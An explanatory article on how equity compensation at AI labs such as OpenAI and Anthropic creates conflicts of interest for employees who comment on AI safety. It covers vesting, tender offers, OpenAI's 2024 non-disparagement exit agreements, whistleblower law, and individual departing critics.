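# Equity stakes held by current and former AI lab employees who comment on AI safety

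## How AI company equity works and when it creates a conflict of interest

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares, options or units whose value follows the company's. Some of these people also comment publicly on how safe AI is. They write the assessments that companies publish with new models, testify before lawmakers and sign open letters, and after they leave they give interviews that warn or reassure the public. Many still hold equity at that point, sometimes because they have had no chance to sell it. How much weight a listener should give to this equity depends on exactly what the speaker holds and whether they could have disposed of it.

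Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay because employees accept a lower starting salary in return for a stake that could later be worth millions, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). At OpenAI, stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026). A few very large awards can pull such an average well above what most employees receive.

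### Grants, vesting and the cliff

A new employee receives a grant, which is a promise of a set number of shares or units. The employee comes to own them gradually through vesting, which usually takes four years in American startups. Most vesting schedules start with a cliff, the minimum time an employee must stay before any equity vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025), written for Carta, a firm that keeps share records for startups, describes the usual pattern, in which nothing vests for a year and then the first 25% vests at once. The rest usually vests monthly or quarterly.

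A hypothetical grant of 4,800 units, worth $250 each on the day of joining, totals $1.2 million. If it vests evenly over 48 months, 100 units vest each month. An employee who leaves after *m* months owns 100 × *m* units, or none if they leave before the cliff.

| Leaves after | Units owned, 12-month cliff | Units owned, six-month cliff | Units owned, no cliff | Value at $250 a unit, once past the cliff |
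|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0 | 0 | 500 | $125,000 |
| 8 months | 0 | 800 | 800 | $200,000 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | $300,000 |
| 30 months | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | $750,000 |
| 48 months | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 | $1,200,000 |

The employee who leaves after 30 months keeps 3,000 units and loses the other 1,800. If the price then doubles to $500, the units they kept are worth $1.5 million. A colleague who stayed has the same $1.5 million plus $900,000 in units still to vest, and the $900,000 depends on keeping the job as well as on the price.

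OpenAI has used all three cliffs in the table within a single year. It cut the wait from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was dropping the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's AI company xAI had made a similar change that summer. OpenAI's aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first equity, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). As a side effect, someone who leaves OpenAI after five months now keeps some equity, whereas in 2024 they would ordinarily have left with none.

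### Stock units, options and profit participation units

The equity that vests can take several forms. A restricted stock unit (RSU) turns into an ordinary share, so it is worth the same as a share. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If the share price is *S* and the exercise price is *K*, the option holder gains *S* − *K*, or nothing when *S* is below *K*.

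That difference can be enormous for people who joined early. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that when Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91. The average option was therefore worth about $80. If the share price halved, that gain would fall to about $38.60, a loss of 52%, close to the 50% loss on an ordinary share. If a more recent hire had an exercise price of $70, the same fall would wipe out their entire $13 gain per option. Two colleagues with the same number of options can therefore have quite different amounts to lose from bad news.

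EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reached its total by multiplying all outstanding options and stock units by $83, an average of about $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees. That total doesn't subtract the roughly $5 billion holders would have to pay in exercise prices. The equity is also unevenly distributed. Cameron cites one estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each. If that is about right, the median employee's stake is closer to $10 million than $44 million.

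Before its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI had its own form of equity. Investors in its for-profit arm bought a claim on the arm's profits instead of ordinary shares, and staff received a similar claim, the profit participation unit (PPU), in place of stock units and options, as Sherwood News explained. A PPU has no exercise price. However, OpenAI capped how much a unit could gain, so a holder whose units had reached the cap could gain nothing more on them from the company's growth and had a good reason to sell. Newer grants are RSUs. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a brochure from the wealth adviser Aspiriant, covers both kinds, and someone who has worked at OpenAI for several years may well own both.

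### Turning equity into cash

Vested equity in a private company is hard to sell because no exchange trades it and the company usually controls who may buy it and when. The main way to sell is through a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their equity. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, by Victor and Woo, reported that outside investors bought employees' profit units in an early OpenAI tender, which ran alongside talks to raise billions of dollars from Microsoft.

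In December 2024 the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI shares at $210 each. Only current and former employees who had held their units for more than two years could sell, and Fortune (2024) put the number who stood to benefit at roughly 400. Later sales were larger, at $6.6 billion in October 2025 (at a valuation of $500 billion) and about $7 billion in August 2026 (at $852 billion). In the 2026 sale OpenAI itself bought the shares from current and former staff, without outside investors, according to 金融界's Chinese-language report *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

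Some employees choose not to sell their shares. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic was preparing a tender offer at a valuation of at least $350 billion. Staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, and 金融界 relayed a possible reason, that some expected a better price if they waited for the stock market listing.

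The other way to cash out is through an initial public offering (IPO), which lists the company's shares on an exchange. Insiders usually can't sell until the end of a lock-up, a waiting period that has traditionally lasted about six months. The lock-up is meant to prevent a rush of sales from driving down the price. Some companies, including Anthropic, release the shares in stages.

One example is Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in late July 2026 after eight months. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in shares, "this huge proportion of my net worth", which he could not legally sell until after an IPO and a lock-up. Under the old 12-month cliff he would have left with no shares. A two-year rule like the one in SoftBank's offer would have barred him from selling in any tender offer. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Deutscher (2026),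 in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it would not list in 2026. If it listed in mid-2027 with a six-month lock-up, Ho could first sell around the end of that year, about 17 months after he left.

Ho publicly urged former colleagues to sell their shares in tender offers if they could, because he thought a 50% fall in the company's value was more plausible than a doubling. That warning could lower the value of his own stake. He was also starting a company to sell training data to AI labs, which could benefit from his argument that the next gains in AI would come from messy tasks that need such data.

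Others have held their equity for longer. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion at the time of SoftBank's offer and at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, about eight times as much. The gain per share is smaller because the company issued new shares, but the stake of someone who left in 2024 and never sold could be worth several times what it was when they left. That person also depends on the company for access to the next share sale. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also put departing employees' vested units at risk if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

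### Private and listed companies

OpenAI remains private, while Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI (Freedman, *Anthropic files for IPO*), went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion (Fore, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, 2026). Anthropic followed on November 19. Its shares closed at $88.30 the next day, which values the company at roughly $1.2 trillion, based on the count of about 13.4 billion shares in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

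When judging a speaker's comments, the biggest difference between public and private company stock is whether the speaker could have sold it. A researcher who leaves Google can sell every vested share within weeks, apart from the periods around financial results when companies restrict trading by staff. If the researcher still owns Google stock three years later, that was a decision. A former OpenAI employee with the same holding may never have had a buyer. It would be unfair to infer faith in the company or greed from the OpenAI holding, and only slightly less unfair to infer either from the Google holding, since many people never get around to selling.

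The companies also differ in how much a remark about AI could affect the share price. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so a damaging report about one of their AI models affects only part of the business. Cameron describes Anthropic as one of the few "pure-play" AI companies, and the same could be said of OpenAI. News that made customers or regulators wary of these two companies' models would affect nearly all of the business their staff hold shares in.

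A company going public must file an S-1, the registration document that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a sale of shares. The S-1 lists the holdings of directors, top executives and the largest shareholders. Directors and senior officers must then report their trades. Ordinary safety researchers don't have to report their holdings or trades, whether their company is listed or private, so the public can't look up their stakes unless they choose to disclose them.

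### What makes it a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, could distort a judgement that others rely on. For example, a doctor's primary interest is the patient's health, and a fee from a drug company is a secondary one. For someone who comments on AI safety, the primary interest is an accurate account of the risks. Equity is a secondary interest, as are salary, reputation and loyalty to friends, and it is not improper to have such interests.

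Under that definition, a conflict of interest exists if the interest could affect someone's judgment, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company hands its case to a colleague without anyone having to show that the judge would have ruled wrongly, which probably nobody, including the judge, could show. Similarly, a safety researcher who owns $5 million of the employer's stock has a conflict of interest, but the stake doesn't establish that the researcher is biased. The researcher may be right, may be wrong for reasons unrelated to money, or may go out of their way to be harsh. The stake is a reason to check the work more carefully, but knowing about it doesn't replace that check.

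Conflicts of interest also vary in size. Suppose a public warning lowered a company's value by 1%, which would be a lot for one person's remark. Ho's holding would lose $7,000, while the average Anthropic holding would lose about $440,000. By this calculation, most employees have little to gain by slanting any single statement, because hardly anything they say will move the price. But this probably understates the problem. A person whose house and retirement depend on one company may find it easier to believe that the company is careful, without calculating anything. For this kind of influence, the share of a person's wealth tied up in the company matters more than the dollar amount. Ho's $700,000 could influence him more than $5 million would influence someone with $50 million elsewhere.

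### Who holds what

"Has a stake in AI" covers people in very different situations.

Current employees who hold company stock have the most at stake financially. Their vested units give them an interest in the share price, while their unvested units and salary give them an interest in keeping their jobs, and therefore in not angering the people who decide on dismissals and future grants.

Former employees who kept their stock still gain or lose money with its price, but they risk less than current employees by criticizing the company because they have no job there to lose. This difference can be smaller than it looks if the company is private and decides who may sell shares in a tender offer.

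A person who owns stock in one lab can benefit from criticizing a rival if the criticism leads customers to switch. People often move between these companies (former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic), so a person may own equity in both an old employer and a new one. Those stakes partly offset each other when the person compares the two labs, but they each add to the financial reason to oppose a law that would slow both companies.

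People can also hold general AI stocks, meaning shares in chip makers, cloud companies or funds that hold many such companies. Ho named Nvidia and Micron as the winners of the race between labs because they sell chips to everyone in it. Owners of these stocks have little reason to favour one lab over another and some reason to want AI spending to continue. A critic with no lab equity may own them, as may almost anyone with a pension, because ordinary index funds hold these companies. A rule that treated every such holding as a conflict would disqualify nearly everybody, though a large, deliberate bet on Nvidia is more of a concern than an index fund.

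### What can be done about it

The least demanding response is to disclose the financial interest, ideally with its kind and size. Saying "I used to work at OpenAI" does not disclose equity, because some former employees hold millions of dollars' worth and others hold none. Saying "I hold vested OpenAI units that I cannot sell, worth about half my savings" gives listeners nearly all the useful information. But disclosure does not remove the conflict, and listeners still have the awkward task of deciding how much to discount the speaker's views.

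Recusal means staying out of a particular decision, as a judge with a conflict of interest does. It works when someone without the same conflict can step in. At a company where almost every employee owns stock, replacing one employee with another changes little, so recusal would mean handing the decision to outsiders.

Divestment, which means selling or giving up the stake, ends the conflict rather than just disclosing it. Employees of listed companies can divest their vested shares whenever trading rules allow, but Ho could not sell his. Someone in his position who wanted to be free of the stake immediately would have to give it up, if the company's terms allowed that, and few people can afford to give up a large part of their net worth.

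A company can also avoid giving its safety assessors a stake in the share price by paying them only in cash. They could still fear losing their salaries, and a lab would have to pay its safety staff very high salaries to compete with stock grants on the scale of OpenAI's. It is easier to withhold equity from a few people in oversight roles. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can choose a majority of the board and is meant to consist of "financially disinterested" trustees. The trust votes through a special class of stock that carries no economic rights. At OpenAI, Altman had no equity in the company and a salary of about $76,000 as of February 2026, according to Fortune. His standing still depended on how OpenAI did, which an audience would have had to consider when assessing his remarks on safety.

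## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

In the spring of 2024, employees who resigned from OpenAI received a contract with a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They were told they had to sign it to keep equity that had already vested. They also had to keep the terms secret, so journalists and lawmakers who asked former staff about OpenAI's safety practices could not tell who was free to answer.

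### How the agreements became public

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Together they had led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned". Outsiders speculated for days, partly because almost nobody who had left OpenAI would talk about it.

Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (May 17, 2024) attributed former employees' silence to an exit agreement she had seen. The agreement bound them for life, and they could not acknowledge that it existed. Those who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, had publicly confirmed that he left without signing.

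After the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman apologised on X the next day. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity and wrote that OpenAI had never used it. On May 22 Vox published a second report by Piper, with the documents. Altman and two other executives, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On May 23 the company wrote to former employees to release most of them.

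### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI's staff held their profit units through a holding company called Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't, their units fell to zero as of the day they left, and they had to return any money paid out on the units since then.

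A general release is a promise not to sue over things that have already happened. Many companies ask departing staff to sign one in exchange for severance pay. Someone who read the Aestas rules when they joined would probably have expected an ordinary release, because the rules describe one covering matters up to the date of departure. But the release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI add much more to it.

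The exit letter repeated the 60-day rule, but the accompanying release expired after seven days. In the release, OpenAI (2024) offered only to let the employee keep units that had already vested, with no severance pay. In return, the employee gave up a long list of legal claims and made several promises about the future.

The most important promise was not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It also protected the company's officers, directors and equity holders. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements or public information, so a former researcher who accurately described a rushed safety test could have broken it. There were exceptions for orders from courts or government agencies and for rights that people cannot legally sign away, such as some rights under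 labour law. Anyone who received such an order had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly.

The employee also agreed to keep the release's terms confidential "now and forever". They could share the terms with a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family, but were liable if any of these people repeated them. The clause doesn't explicitly mention the agreement's existence, but a former employee who explained that they had promised not to criticise OpenAI would have revealed one of the terms.

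If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity and damages. Disputes went to private arbitration, and the loser paid the winner's legal fees. A former employee who tested the clause would have risked the equity and the cost of the case, and the public would probably never have heard the arguments.

Vox reported that in two cases OpenAI's exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative refused. Another representative told a second employee that not signing could affect their equity and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

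After a former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI sent him different papers. It no longer wrote that he would lose his units, but that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. The Aestas rules supported this threat, since they let the manager, an OpenAI company, decide who could sell, how many units and at what price. They also barred members from transferring units without the company's consent. OpenAI could therefore prevent a former employee from selling or transferring his units for years and still truthfully claim that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

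The same rules also let OpenAI remove a member if it decided in good faith that their continued membership was "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel their vested units. Vox described this power as applying to any employee the company terminated. The Aestas, LLC text is narrower, though a company could argue that a persistent public critic met the test. OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time for the units' fair market value. The protection this gave would have depended on how OpenAI calculated that value, because no exchange set a price.

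A court might have refused to enforce parts of the exit agreements. Employees could have argued that they had agreed to release claims but not to stay silent, and that OpenAI gave them nothing in return except equity they already owned. But few people would want to test this in court. Suppose a former employee held $2 million of units and saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would try to take them and succeed. A critical blog post would have an expected cost of $200,000, before legal fees.

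### Why silence is harder to correct for than bias

Equity normally creates bias because its holders lose money when the share price falls. A warning that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost Andrew Ho only $7,000 of his $700,000 holding. Under the 2024 exit terms, someone with the same holding could have lost all of it. Praise could not have triggered that loss, but criticism could have, even if it had no effect on the share price.

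The threat was also strongest for the people who knew most. Staff who left before any of their equity vested had little to lose by refusing to sign, while someone who had spent five years on safety research might have had most of their wealth at stake.

Listeners who know about a shareholder's bias can partly correct for it by treating the shareholder's reassurance with some caution and looking for other evidence. They can't make the same correction for statements that nobody makes. Suppose 20 people leave a company, of whom 12 think it is careful about safety and eight think it is reckless. If the eight stay quiet to protect their equity, the public hears only from the 12. Even a listener who knows that all 12 hold stock, and discounts their praise, has no sign that the other eight disagree.

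Disclosure would normally be the first remedy, but the contract's secrecy clause barred former employees from revealing the condition attached to their OpenAI units, which was what the audience most needed to know. They could have mentioned holding the units without breaking the clause.

A former employee's silence did not necessarily mean they had a criticism to make. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year before the Vox reports, wrote that he signed only to avoid losing his vested equity. He had not intended to criticise OpenAI at the time, but was disappointed to give up the right to do so. Before May 2024, outsiders could not have distinguished him from someone who had serious complaints but stayed silent.

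### What Altman and other executives knew

In his apology, Altman wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Gizmodo contrasted that statement with documents signed by senior executives, which Vox published a few days later. The evidence varies by executive.

Altman signed the Aestas agreement on April 10, 2023, thirteen months before the apology. His name appears three times on the signature page because he signed for both the manager and the members. The agreement contains the 60-day rule, the power to cancel units and control over tender offers. When Vox asked how these clauses could have been included without his knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

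Altman's signature is good evidence that he had the chance to know about the clause. It doesn't prove that he read the relevant page of an agreement more than 50 pages long, and chief executives sign many documents on their lawyers' advice. But this agreement governed the largest part of many employees' pay, and the clause was unusual enough that a careful lawyer would probably have pointed it out. His account is possible, but only if he was surprisingly inattentive.

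A similar defence would be harder for Kwon and Lightcap to make. Kwon, then general counsel, signed the short exit letter, which required employees to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". The release names Lightcap, the chief operating officer, as its signatory. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier and that the delay was his responsibility. Exit papers published by Vox still had the old terms as late as April 29, 2024, less than three weeks before the first report.

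The question came up again in court in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for caution, but he also told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if the lawsuit succeeded. His declaration shows that at least one employee did not believe Altman's denial, but it remains unproven whether Altman had read the clause.

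### The message of May 23

OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the message freed a majority of past employees from those clauses. OpenAI also wrote that it would no longer enforce promises not to recruit its staff, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

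This large concession came within a week of the first article, but it didn't cover every power OpenAI had over a former employee's units.

| OpenAI's power | Position after the message |
|---|---|
| Cancel vested units if the person did not sign a release | OpenAI promised not to use it |
| Recover units from someone who criticised the company | Given up, except where the non-disparagement clause was mutual |
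| Recover units from someone who leaked confidential information | Unclear, because OpenAI promised not to "cancel" units but did not mention recovering them as damages |
| Buy units back at fair market value | Not mentioned |
| Decide who may sell in a tender offer | Not mentioned |

In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior employees were more likely to have the bargaining power to negotiate one, so the exception could have covered some of the people whose views the public would most want to hear. OpenAI did not publish a list of the people it covered.

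Some former staff also worried that the message only stated OpenAI's intentions, which could change. That objection seems weaker, since a court might well hold OpenAI to a written promise that hundreds of people had relied on. Access to tender offers was a more serious problem. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Hilton replied that many people would still be afraid to speak, because OpenAI had already used access to sales as a threat. He asked for a legally enforceable guarantee of equal access.

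In late June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI would treat current and former staff alike in its tender offers. Former staff could then take part in the sale to SoftBank that December (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*) and in the company's own buyback in August 2026. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI did not exclude former employees as a group, but it doesn't show whether any particular critic had trouble selling. OpenAI also kept control over transfers, warning in a public notice (OpenAI, 2025) that nobody could transfer its equity, or even pledge it as security for a loan, without its written consent.

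### The "right to warn" letter and whistleblower law

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. The second request would cover excluding someone from a tender offer as well as cancelling their vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and for protection for people who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed.

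The Verge described all thirteen signatories as former OpenAI employees, but two came from Google DeepMind and some of the six who signed anonymously still worked at OpenAI. The current employees' anonymity is understandable, since they could lose their jobs and unvested units and had learned less than a month earlier what the exit papers had contained.

The letter contained few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that employees' agreements could explain this, because the signatories could not reveal more. That is plausible, but a sceptic could answer that the letter would contain just as few if they had nothing more to reveal. By then OpenAI had lifted most non-disparagement clauses, and the remaining limit was confidentiality, so former staff could call the company reckless but could not freely publish the internal documents that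 might have proved it.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators and required staff to give up federal whistleblower awards. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a large case, and its rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report to it.

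The exit release supports part of this complaint. Employees explicitly kept the right to file charges with government agencies and cooperate with investigations, but OpenAI had them waive any money they might receive if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The company could have argued that the waiver did not cover SEC awards, which come from a government fund, but a departing employee without a lawyer might easily have thought it did. The SEC has fined other companies for severance agreements that made staff waive such awards.

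Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman the same month, asking among other things whether OpenAI would commit not to enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements and to remove any other terms that could penalise employees who raised concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa separately asked for copies of OpenAI's agreements. Altman wrote publicly on August 1 that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

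Later legislation deals more with retaliation in general than with equity. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, prohibits large AI developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities or to managers. Barring someone who made such a report from selling shares could plausibly count as retaliation. But the law protects only employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents, which leaves out many colleagues who might notice a problem. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would go further by covering former employees and barring agreements that waive its protections.

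Neither gives people a general right to tell the public. This mattered in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, explained that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns internally, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, agreed that the three probably would not qualify for protection. There seems to be no public record of what equity the researchers held or whether they kept it.

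### Anthropic's severance agreements

In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had asked some departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them confidential. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum.

McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had never tied these terms to vested equity and had begun removing them at the start of June because they conflicted with its mission. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some of the earlier wording had been unclear about whether people could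 mention the agreements.

Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had also signed the "right to warn" letter, disputed the last point. He wrote that his agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him from it.

If McCandlish's account of the equity is right, Anthropic's terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's. A departing employee who refused to sign would have lost severance pay but kept their vested equity. Nanda did not dispute that they would have kept the equity. The public can check OpenAI's terms in the contracts Vox published, but the claim about Anthropic's equity rests mainly on the company's own statements.

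For audiences, though, the OpenAI and Anthropic cases were similar. Someone who read a former Anthropic employee's neutral remarks in 2023 could not have known whether the company had paid that person not to criticise it. Anthropic's promise not to enforce these agreements covered only safety concerns, and people can disagree about whether a complaint about the company's lobbying or treatment of staff is one. Less is publicly known about the exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and it is also worth asking whether their former staff agreed not to criticise them.

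### Saying publicly that one is free to speak

Former lab employees often move into jobs where others rely on their independence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a May 2024 post on LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's exit agreements, while only five had publicly reported being released. At least 12 of the former employees it listed worked on AI policy and six on safety evaluations, some of them in government institutes. The post did not show that any particular person had signed, and it asked those who were not bound to say so publicly.

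Some internet companies use a warrant canary when the law forbids them to reveal a secret government demand for data. The company regularly publishes a statement that it has received no such demand, and removes the statement if one arrives. Similarly, a person can post a dated note that they are under no non-disparagement agreement, and take it down if they sign one. The method relies on courts being much less likely to make someone keep publishing a false statement than to enforce a promise to keep an agreement secret.

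A missing statement tells readers more when more of the people who aren't bound post one. Suppose 100 people have left a company and ten of them are still bound. If 45 of the 90 others post a statement, 55 people are silent and about 18% of those are bound. If 80 post, only 20 are silent and half of them are bound. One person's statement therefore reveals little about anyone else, but silence would reveal a great deal if posting were a custom that nearly everyone followed. Such a custom would also put pressure on people who stay silent for harmless reasons, such as not having heard of it.

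A government institute or outside evaluator could avoid this problem by requiring applicants to confirm in writing that they are free to criticise every company whose models they will assess, and by publishing the answers. Anyone still barred from criticising one of those companies would have to get a release before starting, or work on other companies' models. That seems a modest requirement for a job that partly involves reporting what is wrong with a company's product.

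A former employee who writes that they are "not under a non-disparagement agreement" may still owe the company confidentiality, as nearly all do. They may also still own units that they can sell only with the company's consent, and a more useful statement would disclose this too.

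## Departing critics who gave up equity and those who kept it

When a former employee of an AI company criticises it in public, listeners often judge how seriously to take the criticism by how much money the person gave up. This reasoning relies on the idea of a costly signal, an act that is credible because it would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. Few people would give up $2 million for the freedom to call a company reckless unless they believed it. The argument depends on details that news reports often blur, especially whether the equity had vested and whether the person actually lost it.

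### Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and left in 2024 without signing the exit agreement, which put his vested units at risk. On the forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should repay some of the loss. When asked how large the loss was, Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth.

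That answer was ambiguous, so another user asked whether, for every $85 the family gave up, it had $100 left or $15. "The latter," Kokotajlo wrote, so the 85% is a share of what the family would have had with the equity included.

TIME put the equity at about $2 million. If that figure and his 85% are both right, the family would have had about $2.35 million with the units and about $350,000 without them. If he instead meant that the equity was worth 85% as much as the family's other assets, they would still have had about $2.35 million after losing it. Both figures are rough, and TIME did not explain where its own came from, but they suggest the family stood to lose most of what it owned.

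Kokotajlo said he wanted to still be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was also still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he cared about being free to speak, but much weaker evidence that he already knew something damaging.

Kokotajlo probably didn't lose his vested units. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman as writing, after the Vox reports, that "vested equity is vested equity". Altman at first invited only people who had signed the old agreements to contact him about them, and a LessWrong user pointed out that this left Kokotajlo out. But OpenAI's May 23 promise not to cancel vested units also covered people who had not signed, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for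 OpenAI* lists Kokotajlo as someone who received the agreement and refused it.

Later accounts mostly fit this. TIME wrote that the refusal "would have cost him" the money, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduced him in a 2025 interview as having risked millions of dollars. But Kokotajlo himself does not seem to have said publicly whether he kept the units, sold some or gave them away.

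His sincerity should be judged by what he expected when he refused. Under OpenAI's papers at the time, he stood to lose all his vested equity, and he wrote about it as already gone. OpenAI's later change of policy doesn't lessen the sacrifice he expected to make, but it does affect his conflict of interest today. A person who gave up his OpenAI equity has no stake in the company, while a person who was willing to give it up but got to keep it may have a large one.

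If he still owns units, his campaigning mostly works against their value. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that in July 2026 proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI labs to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. These measures seem unlikely to raise the price of OpenAI's shares. A short statement from him on whether he still owns units would nevertheless be useful and easy to make.

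### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon gave up something different, though his case is often described as the same kind of sacrifice. He resigned in September 2026 with a long post on X, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

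Coxon told reporters that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Axios wrote in the headline that he "gave up his equity to leave the company", but he had not yet earned that equity, because Anthropic makes new staff wait six months before any vests. He also said that he still held equity in OpenAI. Axios did not report the size of the Anthropic grant or the OpenAI stake.

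Someone with the hypothetical grant of $1.2 million over four years would have received $150,000 by staying those two extra months. Coxon's actual grant may have been much larger or smaller. If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic listed on the stock market.

He used the equity to answer the charge that warnings about extinction are really advertising because they imply the product is powerful. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in his post. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

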